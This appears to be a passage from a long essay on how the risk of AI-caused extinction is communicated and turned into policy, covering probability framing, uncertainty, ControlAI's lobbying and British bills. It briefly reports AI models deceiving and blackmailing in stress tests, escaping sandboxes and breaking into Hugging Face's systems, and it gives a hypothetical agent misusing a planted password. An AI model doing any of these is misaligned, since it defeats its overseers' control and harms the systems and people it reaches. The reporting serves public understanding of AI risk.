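A weather forecaster's probabilities can be checked against how often it rains. Of 100 days given a 10 percent chance of rain, about 10 should be wet. A probability of human extinction can't be checked this way, because extinction can happen only once and would leave nobody to record it. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, made a similar complaint in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, saying that scientific claims need to be open to disproof.

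Price replies that the difference is one of degree. The engineers who feared for the space shuttle *Challenger* had no large trials to draw on either, and people who manage risk commonly have to use rough, disputed estimates from experts. That is a good reason to use the numbers when a decision can't wait, but it is less help to a campaigner whose opponent asks where the number came from. The *Challenger* engineers could answer that they had designed the seals, while AI researchers are estimating the behaviour of systems that don't exist yet. Saeri and colleagues openly describe their figures as summaries of expert belief rather than real-world frequencies.

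Forecasters can make part of the claim checkable by predicting events that might lead up to a catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely AI was to cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert said 62 percent, the median superforecaster 70 percent and the public 35 percent. Others can score the record of someone who makes many forecasts like this, but a good record on medium-sized accidents wouldn't prove much about extinction.

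Even a checkable event needs careful definition. The institute also asked when the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds. Two days after the survey closed in June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to two of its models. The order didn't count under the institute's rules because Anthropic had already released the models, though many newspaper readers would have counted it.

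### What people hear in "unlikely"

Many scientists express probabilities in words instead of numbers. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, officially defines "unlikely" as a probability below 33 percent and "very likely" as one above 90 percent. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a test of this vocabulary on almost 11,000 people in 17 languages. They read eight sentences from IPCC reports and estimated the probability each one expressed. In every sample, people's estimates were closer to 50 percent than the scientists had meant.

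Most readers took "very likely" to mean about 70 percent, according to Fordham University, where Budescu works. FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language* reports that only 27 percent of people read the IPCC's probability terms as intended, and 40 percent did when they also saw the numbers. Printing the range beside the word helps, but more than half of readers still misunderstand. Redefining the words to match ordinary usage, as Budescu proposed, raised correct readings from 26 to about 40 percent among Australians and Britons.

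Professionals also disagree about what probability words mean. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, 10 of 19 avalanche forecasters took "likely" to mean 50 percent or less. One took it to mean that 8 slopes in 100 would avalanche. The study suggests that some forecasters consider even 10 percent high for an event as bad as an avalanche. Similarly, an AI researcher who calls extinction "a serious possibility" might mean 2 percent or 40 percent, and a legislator couldn't tell which without asking.

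Scientists who applied the IPCC's vocabulary to AI would also describe a 10 percent chance of extinction as "unlikely", which would be an odd message. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, 2025) reports eight experiments, with 4,150 people, that compared "unlikely" with phrases meant to express the same odds, such as "a small probability". When scientists called an outcome "unlikely", people thought that fewer scientists agreed about it and that the claim had less evidence behind it.

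The research on IPCC risk language is a rare test of equivalence framing on a real public issue. *Public trust in science undermined by IPCC risk language* (University of Essex, 2025) gives Juanchich's explanation that "there is a small chance" directs attention to reasons something might happen. "Unlikely" presumably directs it to reasons it won't. By the same logic, "there is a small chance that AI will kill everyone" should do better than the equally accurate "AI is unlikely to kill everyone". The advantage may be modest, because in the climate research it shrank when the projected outcome was more extreme than people expected, and most people don't expect extinction.

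### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

An expert might leave out the range around an estimate for fear of looking ignorant. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested how stating uncertainty affects trust in four experiments and a field trial on the BBC News website. They expressed uncertainty in words or numerical ranges in short news texts, some on contested subjects such as immigration. People trusted facts less when they already disagreed with them, but their opinions didn't change how they reacted to the uncertainty.

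Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, tested COVID-19 statistics in an experiment with 10,519 people. Giving a numerical range made the number seem slightly less trustworthy but made no difference to how much people trusted its source. This suggests that officials can give a range, such as "between 4,000 and 5,000 cases", with little loss of trust.

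The COVID-19 study's result may not carry over to estimates of extinction risk. Readers take a range around a case count to mean that the count may be slightly off, but they take a range from 0 to 70 percent to mean that experts disagree about almost everything. Nobody in the study had to decide whether a range that wide was worth anything. An expert could make readers less likely to dismiss such figures by giving her own estimate, explaining her reasons and adding that colleagues disagree.

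### What a 1 percent risk weighs

If audiences simply ignored small probabilities, campaigners would have little use for them. The best-known theory of choice under risk predicts the reverse. In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman, who had run the disease experiment, published a formula for how heavily people weigh a probability when they make a choice. For losses it is

w(p) = p^g / (p^g + (1 − p)^g)^(1/g)

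where p is the stated probability and g is 0.69, a value they estimated from choices between money gambles. If g were 1, the weight would equal the probability.

A 1 percent risk weighs about as much as a 4 percent risk would if people treated probabilities at face value. Its weight is 0.01^0.69 / (0.01^0.69 + 0.99^0.69)^(1/0.69), which is 0.0417 / 1.0508, or 0.0397.

| Stated risk | Weight in the decision |
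|---|---|
| 0.08% | 0.7% |
| 1% | 4% |
| 5% | 11% |
| 10% | 17% |
| 50% | 45% |
| 90% | 77% |

On this theory, campaigners have little reason to inflate the probability of harm, because raising it tenfold, from 1 to 10 percent, increases its weight in people's judgments only about fourfold. When experts disagree over whether the chance is 1 or 10 percent, the public will see the difference as smaller than it is.

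The formula also predicts which remedies people will prefer. Cutting a risk from 10 percent to 9 lowers its weight by about one point, while cutting it from 1 percent to zero lowers it by about four. People should therefore value a promise to remove a danger more than an equal reduction in a larger one. They would then prefer banning AI until it is proved safe to tests that reduce the risk. But American voters preferred mandatory standards to such a ban by about three to one. Perhaps they thought standards would remove the danger, or they thought more about the drawbacks of a ban.

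Tversky and Kahneman's participants knew the odds and were playing for money. The formula describes how people respond to a probability they accept, not whether they will accept one.

### When people ignore the risk instead

The simplest reason people neglect a risk is that they don't believe in it. A probability of zero has a weight of zero, so a voter who considers the whole idea science fiction won't be moved by an argument over whether the risk is 5 or 10 percent. But a sceptic who accepts that the experts might be right still assigns the risk a small probability, and the weighting formula gives small probabilities disproportionate weight.

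People also round small chances down to nothing. In their 1979 version of prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky wrote that people either ignore very unlikely events or give them too much weight. The later formula covers only the overweighting, so a campaigner can't use it to predict whether a listener will treat 1 percent as 4 percent or as zero.

Personal experience can make a rare danger seem rarer than it is. If something goes wrong on 1 percent of occasions, about 82 people in 100 will not see it in 20 occasions, and many of them will conclude that it doesn't happen. Years of harmless chatbot use can have the same effect, although they are little evidence of whether companies can control a far more capable system.

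A listener can also believe a risk is large and still put it aside, as most of the American voters who expected extinction did in the poll Jain describes. Presenting a different probability would not help much with people who already accept a frightening one.

In psychology, "probability neglect" means that people find an outcome so frightening that they react to it in the same way whatever the odds. This helps campaigners get attention, but it would make it harder for a government to get credit for a law that cut the risk from 10 percent to 1 percent.

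### A test result without its conditions

People can drop the conditions from laboratory results as easily as from forecasts. Anthropic's researchers have seen models behave deceptively in stress tests and resort to blackmail in simulated settings, and one model broke out of a simulated sandbox, a sealed-off computer for testing software. Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'* lists these results and adds that they don't show that current systems can escape into the real world.

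News reports can omit the conditions under which a rate was measured. In a hypothetical test of how an AI agent behaves when security is poor, testers deliberately leave a password where the agent can find it. The agent uses the password in 8 of 200 tasks, or 4 percent. A newspaper then reports that the AI breaks the rules 4 percent of the time.

Suppose a newspaper reports that an AI agent misuses passwords in 4% of tasks, based on a test in which every task left a password where the agent could find it. If only 1 in 1,000 ordinary tasks does so, the agent would misuse a password in 4 tasks out of 100,000, and the newspaper has overstated the rate a thousandfold. But if customers give such agents 10 million tasks a day, there would be 400 cases every day, so the company's reply that this was only an artificial test would be at least as misleading as the headline.

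The rate of 1 task in 25 depends on the weakened sandbox, the testers' choice of tasks and how openings arise outside the laboratory. It could also be too low, since some models have reportedly tried to deceive evaluators. A campaigner can keep the meaning in one sentence: "When testers left a password lying around, the AI used it in 1 task out of 25." This sentence includes the condition and is still short and concrete.

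### Numbers that travelled

Estimates of the probability of extinction have reached a mass audience. After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, CBS News put Hubinger's estimate in a headline, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026). Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and AI pioneer, told the BBC that 10 percent within a decade "doesn't seem an unreasonable estimate", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026). The figure made the news even though he said in the same interview that "nobody knows how to estimate it".

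The estimate lost accuracy as it spread. Hubinger had given it as a personal view covering ten years, and had said that the risk from current models was low. The L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) quoted him correctly in the article, but its summary attributed the estimate to "AI safety researchers at Anthropic" and placed the danger in "this decade", which had about four years left. No one can tell how much of the attention was due to the number, since it came with a young researcher leaving his job and accusing two companies of gambling with people's lives.

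Comparisons also spread, and the best known is to boarding a plane with a 10 percent chance of crashing. Price puts the number of commercial flights at about 100,000 a day, so about 10,000 would crash daily at that rate. The comparison supplies much of what a bare probability lacks, including a crash, an airline to blame and an obvious thing to do. But it also adds assumptions. A passenger can take another flight, while a citizen can't opt out of a world with superintelligence, and "don't board" is an argument for a halt to AI development rather than for inspections.

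Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the field, has compared the current path to Russian roulette. With one bullet in six chambers, the risk is 16.7 percent, close to the mean answer in the 2023 survey and more than three times the median. Few people who hear the comparison will work out the odds, but they will understand that someone is choosing to take the risk.

Climate science is the most serious counterexample, because a movement grew up around findings that scientists express as probabilities. In 2021 the IPCC estimated that people could emit about 500 billion more tonnes of carbon dioxide, counting from the start of 2020, and keep a 50 percent chance of holding warming to 1.5 degrees. Campaigners could call this probabilistic, conditional estimate a carbon budget and accuse governments of exceeding it, because emissions can be counted in tonnes for each country, company and flight. The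 count lets them link a decision today to the probability of warming in 2100. AI has no agreed unit of risk that a campaigner could add up by company.

### Blame and remedy

Most of this evidence suggests that audiences can handle a small chance of disaster. They misread words for probability, but numbers help. They lose little trust when a source admits uncertainty, and once they accept a small probability, they tend to give it more weight than it deserves. Communicators can state a probability and still convey well enough that the danger is real and how bad it is, but it is much harder to frame blame and remedy this way.

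Extinction warnings already lack an identifiable victim, and stating the harm as a probability makes them even harder to frame. If a company imposes a 10 percent risk of disaster, then nine times in ten the disaster never comes and the company looks as if it was right all along. Blame is also easy to divide. If five companies impose equal, independent risks that combine to a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, each imposes a risk of about 2.1 percent (0.979^5 ≈ 0.9) and could truthfully say that it is about 98 percent safe.

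People can still assign blame when harm is only probable. The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues judged AI users and the public to be the most vulnerable, and gave AI developers, governments, regulators and standards bodies the most responsibility for dealing with the risks. Campaigners could turn that finding into an injustice claim. People also blame drunk drivers who get home safely, because those drivers exposed others to a risk without their consent. The Future of Life Institute uses the same reasoning when it complains that AI developers never asked humanity for permission.

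A probability is even less help in choosing a remedy, because it doesn't show how much licences, a pause or more research would achieve. Saeri and colleagues came closest to addressing this by asking experts for two estimates, one for business as usual and one for a world with "pragmatic mitigations". Experts put 18 of the 24 risks above a 10 percent chance of catastrophe under business as usual, and five with the mitigations. Presenting both numbers is far better than presenting either alone. But the experts assessed the mitigations together, so the estimates don't show how much any single law would help, and Saeri and colleagues warn that small changes to their definitions could push some risks across the 10 percent line.

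Replacing statistics with stories may not increase support for a policy. *Negative Anecdotes Reduce Policy Support* describes three online experiments in which 901 people in Britain read statistics, anecdotes or both about six policies, including meat taxes and 20 mph speed limits. Evidence that a policy worked didn't significantly raise support, whether people read statistics, anecdotes or both. Anecdotes about a policy failing lowered support, although adding statistics sometimes reduced this effect. People's written answers showed that they also cared about things like fairness.

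The experiments were about whether policies work rather than whether dangers are real, so they don't show that a bereaved parent's story would fail to raise concern. They suggest that an opponent with one story about a start-up ruined by safety paperwork has an advantage over a supporter with a chart. Supporters might do better to argue that a safety rule is fair, for example because the biggest companies would pay most of the cost.

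### Turning a probability into a rule

Legislators have dealt with drunk driving by defining the offense as a measurable event, so that courts don't have to estimate the probability of harm. Most drunk drivers on most nights don't hit anyone, and a prosecutor could never prove how likely a particular driver was to do so. Most American states instead set a limit of 0.08 percent alcohol in the blood. The limit is somewhat arbitrary, but police can test for it, drivers can know it in advance, and someone who exceeds it is plainly to blame.

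The most direct equivalent for AI would be a legal limit on the risk itself, such as a ban on any system with more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. Nobody could enforce it. A regulator who polled the researchers in the 2023 survey would get answers on both sides of the limit. Testing would help only up to a point. If a system completes about 3,000 independent trials without a failure, testers can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, because a system that failed that often would have only a 5 percent chance of a clean record. For the 1 in 10 million that Price borrows from aviation, they would need about 30 million trials. The trials would also have to resemble real use, and no one can run a realistic trial of an AI takeover.

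With a limit on something measurable, campaigners don't have to defend a probability of extinction. A law could apply once a developer uses more than a set amount of computation, or once a test shows that a system has a dangerous ability, such as giving a beginner working instructions for a biological weapon. The developer would then have to add safeguards or hold back the release. Campaigners could point to a specific event, a responsible company and a required remedy. But the limit can become a worse guide to danger as developers learn to get more ability from less computation. A system might also show no dangerous ability in weapons tests and still evade its makers' control.

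Legislators could also require the tests without setting a pass mark, and leave a regulator to judge the results. Such a law would be easier to enact and update, but it would move the debate over acceptable risk to an office few voters will hear of. A company that tested a system, found a problem and released it anyway might not have broken any rule.

Another approach is to shift the burden of proof to developers. A campaigner who claims a 10 percent risk has to defend that number against experts who say zero. If the law instead requires the developer to show that a system is safe, the developer has to rebut the experts who say 20 or 70 percent. The *Statement on Superintelligence* takes this approach when it asks for "broad scientific consensus" before anyone may build superintelligence. Legislators who adopted it would have to say how broad the consensus must be, since a single dissenting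 researcher could otherwise block every system indefinitely.

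## What lawmakers and officials respond to

To act on a belief that companies may lose control of AI, a legislator needs a measure to propose, a law or power to attach it to, and colleagues who will vote for it. Citizens can worry about AI in general, but officials tend to see a problem through their own mandates. In 2026 financial regulators warned that frontier AI threatened the security of companies' systems and data, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. The British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an AI law because of threats to human rights, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

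Officials also need a legal category, and no statute has one for AI that might kill everyone. Before a minister can stop a company from running an AI system, her lawyers have to decide whether it is a product, a piece of critical infrastructure or a threat to national security, because each category comes with different powers and falls under a different department.

Lawmakers have little time to study AI risk. Leticia García Martínez briefs British parliamentarians for ControlAI, a non-profit that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025) reports that MPs typically have three to five staff, mostly busy with constituency work, and that some members of the House of Lords have none. She found that 80 to 85 percent of the parliamentarians she met were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from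 occasionally using a chatbot. One interrupted her explanation of the danger to ask for something practical, since awareness alone was no help to a lawmaker. Since then, she has mentioned possible next steps much earlier in her meetings, according to *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*.

### Three streams

In the late 1970s the American political scientist John Kingdon interviewed people in and around the federal government about health and transport policy. He wanted to know why officials take up some subjects and ignore others. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) he described three streams that run mostly independently of one another:

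- Problems are conditions that officials have come to believe they should do something about, often after a crisis or a change in some statistic.
- Policies are proposals that specialists have been circulating and revising, sometimes for years.
- Politics covers elections, changes of government, the public mood and pressure from organised groups.

Legislation on an issue is most likely to pass when a recognized problem, a workable proposal and favorable politics come together, which Kingdon called a policy window. These windows close quickly, so they usually benefit people who already have a proposal ready.

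A campaigner's frame mainly affects the problem stream, by persuading officials that a condition is a problem and that they are responsible for addressing it. How much this helps depends on the policy and political streams. If each stream is favourable in one month out of five, independently of the others, all three will coincide in one month out of 125, or about once a decade. A better frame that doubles the odds in the problem stream would cut the average wait to about five years. Always having a workable bill ready would cut it to about two years, even with the old frame. Real streams affect one another, since a disaster can change the political mood as well as the problem, but the example helps explain why an experienced lobbyist may spend more effort on drafting a bill than on improving the frame.

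### What ControlAI told parliamentarians

ControlAI has tried to work on all three streams in Britain and has talked about extinction from the start. Between September 2024 and February 2026, García Martínez held more than 150 meetings, 140 of them introductory briefings. Fourteen of those were with staff alone. Members of the House of Commons made up 42 percent of the sample, members of the House of Lords 35 percent, and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures 22 percent.

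She asked each of them to support a short statement. It says that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and heads of AI companies have called for action on the risk of extinction from AI. It praises specialised AI for its contribution to science and medicine, warns that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security", and asks the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems.

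MPs and their staff predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction" when ControlAI showed them its draft statement. By May 2025, one in three of the lawmakers ControlAI's representative had met had signed. By May 2026, the statement had 125 supporters, 93 of them in Westminster, and about one in two lawmakers signed after a briefing, according to an assessment on the Effective Altruism Forum co-written by lgonza. Its writers belong to a group that collaborates with ControlAI, and they let ControlAI comment on a draft of the assessment.

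The predictions were wrong, but the statement's wording makes it easier to sign than the people who made them may have assumed. The sentence about extinction reports what other people have said. Supporters themselves assert only that superintelligence would compromise security and that the government should keep a promise. García Martínez counts a signature as acknowledging the concern about extinction, which is fair because the word is hard to miss. But a cautious MP could defend her signature to a journalist without saying that she expects anyone to die.

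García Martínez also credits much of what worked in the meetings to citing other people's authority. If she opened by saying that AI poses an extinction risk, parliamentarians were likely to ask "How so?", and she had to prove it herself. If she instead handed them the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement with its list of signatories, they would read the names and begin to ask what had worried these people. Some objected that company heads were only hyping their products. She replied that Geoffrey Hinton had left Google to speak about the risks, and that some employees had been willing to give up millions of dollars in shares to do the same.

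She also compared AI with bridges, medicines and aircraft, whose makers have to demonstrate safety before the public uses them. A listener who rejects the comparison has to argue that AI is unlike those industries or that their rules are too strict. Because parliamentarians have to explain their positions to constituents, she gave them lines they could repeat, such as "AI is grown, not built". Party mattered less than she had expected, and often less than a background in computer science or a child who worked in technology.

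Some of the growth had little to do with wording. The first ten supporters were the hardest to win, and the next 30 or 40 came steadily through individual briefings. After that, supporters introduced colleagues, and MPs found it easier to join people they trusted. Constituents' emails helped a little. By lgonza's estimate, ControlAI's British subscribers sent more than 10,000 emails, which directly produced five to ten supporters.

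### From signatures to a bill

In December 2025 some MPs used debates and newspaper articles to call for a ban on superintelligence, and the next month the House of Lords held two debates on the subject, one about an international moratorium. On 18 March 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, and colleagues proposed an amendment to a government bill on cyber security. It would have let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency, defined as a reasonable likelihood of large-scale harm to life, national security or critical infrastructure. Operators would have had to install the necessary equipment and rehearse shutdowns, and could have challenged an order in the High Court, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. Eleven MPs from three parties backed the amendment, but the government did not.

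Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, later proposed a similar power in the Lords and called it a "vital safety net" (TechRadar, *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*). On 8 September Sobel introduced a bill, drafted by ControlAI, to ban superintelligence. It would create criminal offences, restrict the "precursors" needed to build superintelligence, and oblige the government to seek a worldwide ban. Within a week, more than 70 MPs and peers had asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill, and the government had replied that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

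In Kingdon's terms, the campaign had a problem and a policy but lacked the politics. OpenAI had disclosed in July that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). The draft bill was ready. But Sobel's was a private member's bill, introduced by an MP who isn't a minister, and few of those become law without government time. Parliament scheduled its second reading for 13 November, and Mondaq considered further progress unlikely. In October the government was still struggling to agree on an alternative, including how far its rules should go and which risks they should address, according to Breese's *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (2026).

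### How much the briefings prove

The campaign has shown that lawmakers will sign a text that mentions extinction, but it is much harder to tell whether talking about extinction won more support than another message would have.

Most of the lawmakers who signed had agreed to a meeting, and those who agree to spend 45 minutes on AI risk are probably more open to the subject than those who ignore the email. ControlAI contacted parliamentarians widely, but García Martínez began with those who had shown an interest in AI, and later meetings often came through supporters' introductions. The rise from one in three to one in two might therefore mean that the pitch improved, or that the later meetings were with more sympathetic lawmakers. News about deepfakes might also have contributed, as García Martínez suggests.

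The briefings also don't account for all 125 supporters. At a rate of 48.5 percent, about 160 meetings would yield about 78 signatures, so more than a third of the supporters must have signed without a briefing or before theirs began. This fits the account of support spreading between colleagues.

lgonza's assessment compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and finds it among the fastest at recruiting parliamentarians for its size. Zero Hour, which wants a law on climate and nature, took about five and a half years to reach 246. These comparisons are useful to a donor choosing between organisations. They can't separate the message from the staff's persistence, and none of the eight campaigns warned about AI in another way.

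Signing a statement is easy for an MP because it doesn't commit her to vote a certain way or require her to defy her party. About half of the 93 Westminster supporters sat in the Commons, so even if all 11 backers of the shutdown amendment were among them, only about a quarter of those MPs took that further step. Still, more than 70 members of the two houses signed the letter to Burnham, which asked for a ban, a much more demanding request than the original statement.

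*The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reports four experiments on ordinary lobbying, which show how badly a campaign can misjudge its effect without a comparison group. In one, a disabled veteran who campaigned for other veterans briefed randomly chosen legislators in a southern American state about pending bills. He had strong relationships in the legislature and met 22 of the 24 legislators assigned to him, but they were no more likely to cosponsor the bills than legislators nobody had briefed. When a member of the legislature's own staff gave other legislators the same information, support among them rose by about four percentage points after allowing for differences between the bills. In the other three experiments, college lobbyists in a northern state emailed legislators and also failed to persuade them.

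If the veteran had only counted the cosponsors among the people he met, he would have found some and might have credited his briefings for their support. The bills concerned benefits and education budgets, on which legislators already had views, so a first briefing on an unfamiliar danger could well have more effect. ControlAI could test this by randomly choosing which lawmakers to approach this year and which to approach next year. It could also open half its meetings with extinction and half with national security, then compare how many lawmakers sign and how many are still active six months later.

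### Whether coverage matters more than framing

Some people who brief officials professionally think framing is mostly beside the point. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, an essay by the head of CeSIA, a French think tank on AI safety, estimates that most of the world's 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk from AI. If so, most of them haven't rejected the argument under any framing, because they haven't seriously discussed it. The essay cites a count by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, which found that senior figures at the European Commission held 97 meetings on AI in 2023, of which 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics.

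A campaign can gain more signatures by briefing more lawmakers than by improving its frame. In a hypothetical parliament of 1,500 members, a campaign has briefed 150 and half of them have signed. A frame that persuaded everyone briefed would have added 75 signatures. Briefing the other 1,350 members with the existing frame would add 135, even if only one in ten signed.

The essay also argues that one conversation rarely changes a mind, so officials need to hear the same warning several times from independent people. By its count, 40 members of the US Congress have publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control, but only about three make personal sacrifices to push for safety.

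The essay's writer runs an organisation that gives such briefings, and says so openly. The writer also estimates, without citing other evidence, that most influential policymakers have never had the conversation. The essay describes a framing problem in detail, so it doesn't show that framing is unimportant. After Anthropic's Mythos model showed how well AI could find security flaws, European officials paid more attention to cyberattacks but not to loss of control or biological weapons. They had heard the warning and put it in a familiar category. The writer wants research on how to move a minister's adviser from "cyber" to "loss of control".

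Framing can also affect who agrees to a meeting. An email about "securing Britain's infrastructure" might get an appointment where one about extinction would not, or it might get lost among 50 others about infrastructure. Nobody has published a test of how the framing of AI risk affects whether national lawmakers agree to meet.

### Experiments and surveys with officials

The closest study to such a test used milder messages. For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (2023), Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank in late 2021 to email more than 7,300 American state legislative offices about AI policy. Some emails told a story, others gave expert information, and the comparison group got only background on the think tank. The emails also emphasised either technological competition or ethics. The researchers counted clicks on further material, webinar registrations and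 webinar attendance.

Schiff and Schiff found that emails with expert information raised legislators' engagement by 28 percent over a plain email, and emails with stories raised it by 34 percent, a difference too small to show that either works better (*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*). If 10 offices in 100 responded to the plain email, about 13 would respond to either of the others. Legislators engaged equally with the ethical and the competitive framing. One story was about the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams, and another was about rivalry between the United States and China.

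The experiment is strong evidence about what legislative offices notice, but noticing is the weakest form of uptake. A staffer who clicks on a story may still advise against the bill. *When "Tried and True" Advocacy Strategies Backfire* (Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues, 2021) tested narrative messages about childcare policy on state legislators and found that stories can reduce support. The experiment also took place in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so few offices would have had firm opinions about AI, and none of its emails was about extinction.

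The largest study to include European officials, *Who, why, and when to regulate AI?*, covered 1,375 people in the EU and the United States. Abendroth-Dias, a doctoral researcher at the Geneva Graduate Institute, interviewed 65 AI experts and government officials, then randomly assigned the other 1,310 people to read about disinformation, job loss or online child safety. Disinformation and child safety influenced conservatives' views of regulation more than those of liberals, who supported regulation more to begin with. This suggests the choice of harm matters most with the people who need persuading. But the 1,310 included policymakers, regulators, lobbyists, academics and members of the public, and the published summary doesn't separate them, so the result may describe voters better than officials.

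The views of local officials are better documented. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 524 elected members of American county, city and township governments in spring 2022 and another 504 a year later, after OpenAI had released ChatGPT. The Long-Term Future Fund provided funding.

| Officials who agreed that government should regulate AI | 2022 | 2023 |
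|---|---|---|
| All | 56% | 74% |
| Democrats | 75% | 84% |
| Republicans | 43% | 68% |

Different people answered each time, so some of the change could come from who took part, but an 18-point rise is large. However, support for particular measures, such as bias audits or rules to make AI "safe, robust, and fair", didn't rise by a statistically reliable amount. Similarly, the pessimistic speech in Battiston and colleagues' study made citizens want intervention but didn't change which interventions they wanted.

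Democrats and Republicans mostly agreed about AI's effects but disagreed about remedies. About half of the officials felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, and 57 percent thought their local government was unlikely to have to make any in the next few years. If a campaigner warned them about loss of control, they would probably say that it wasn't their job to deal with it.

Hatz and colleagues also ran a small framing experiment. Half the officials first read a prompt about children born in their community today, some of whom might still be alive in 2100. All the officials then judged whether AI's overall effect on the country up to 2100 would be good or bad. Those who read the prompt were more positive by 0.12 points on a five-point scale, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The prompt mentioned no danger, so the experiment was a weak test of warnings, but it suggests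 that inviting officials to think about future generations will not alarm them by itself.

### The security frame

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced that it would focus on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child abuse, and not on bias or freedom of speech. At the Munich Security Conference that month, he also warned that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic". The change moved the institute's focus away from some present harms, as critics of extinction talk had feared, but the government gave security, not extinction, as its reason.

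The security frame is useful to officials because protecting the country is already a government's job, with ministries, budgets and emergency powers to match. It also lets a minister act before anyone has been harmed. People who fear extinction can use it to fit an unprecedented danger into an existing legal category.

Sobel's bill defines a superintelligent system as one that could seriously damage the security of the United Kingdom because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the human authorities. The definition doesn't mention extinction or consciousness, or try to measure intelligence. In the Commons, Sobel described such a system as a rogue power inside Britain's own data centres and told MPs that "we need to take back control". The campaign to leave the European Union won the 2016 referendum with that slogan. By using it, Sobel, a Labour MP, appealed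 to a value that many of his opponents hold.

ControlAI's head, Andrea Miotti, frames superintelligence as both an extinction risk and a national security threat. *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* argues that autonomous AI systems could overpower governments and so undermine every nation's sovereignty. ControlAI's first-year results (Miotti, 2026) describe its supporters as lawmakers who recognise superintelligence as "a national security threat", although its stated mission is to avert extinction. By that account, the group had briefed 279 lawmakers by March 2026, including more than 100 in Canada and Germany, and its work had led to hearings in the Canadian Parliament. The witnesses included the machine learning professor David Krueger.

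A government can accept that AI is a security risk and still choose a different response. The British government calls its AI institute a security body, but it rejected both the ban and the "kill switch". Ministers who see AI as a security matter may conclude that their country should have the strongest systems before its rivals do, and the race with China makes this easy to argue. They may also handle the subject in private, so campaigners and voters can't see whether anything is happening.

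### Frames written into law

Once a legislature writes a framing of AI risk into a legal category, that framing determines who has to do what. The measures below turn worries about AI into duties in several ways.

| Measure | What the danger counts as | What triggers the rule | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | An unsafe product | Supplying a system for a listed use, such as hiring | The supplier checks it first |
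| EU AI Act, most powerful general models | A risk to society as a whole | Very large training computation, among other criteria | The developer tests the model, reduces risks and reports incidents |
| AI LEAD Act, US Senate, 2025 | A defective product | Harm to somebody | The injured person sues |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act, US Senate, 2025 | Loss of control and deception by AI | Plans to release an advanced system | The developer submits to evaluation |
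| British shutdown amendment, 2026 | An emergency | A reasonable likelihood of large-scale harm | A minister orders a shutdown |
| Sobel's bill, 2026 | A threat to national security | Building a system able to defeat the authorities | The developer must not build it |

The EU built most of its AI Act on the model it uses for toys and machinery, in which a supplier has to show that a product meets set requirements before selling it. The Center for American Progress's *Regulating AI in the evolving transatlantic landscape* describes the Act as a tiered, risk-based system that protects individual rights. This frame is familiar to European officials and covers present harms well, but it is less suited to a danger that might arise inside a laboratory before the company sells anything. A passage in the Act's preamble mentions problems of control and AI acting against human intentions, so officials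 who want to pursue loss of control have some text to rely on, though most of the Act is about other things.

Liability is attractive because no regulator has to predict which systems are dangerous. A company that expects to pay for harm has a reason to prevent it, and parents who have lost a child can take their complaint to court. Liability works badly for the worst outcomes, because no company can pay for damage that exceeds its own value, and no one could sue after human extinction.

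Evaluation before release suits legislators who accept that AI could get out of control but don't want to ban anything. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, sponsored both of the 2025 American bills in the table, each with a different Democrat. A legislator can evidently treat AI both as a defective product and as something that might evade its makers.

A ban matches the extinction warning most closely but is the hardest measure to define. Nobody can observe whether a system could defeat the authorities until someone has built it, so Sobel's bill would also restrict precursors. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have also proposed a ban on superintelligence, along with a moratorium on AI development until the country has safety rules, according to Mondaq. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) attributes the American and British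 bills to growing fear that powerful systems will escape human control.

### Whether public opinion moves policy

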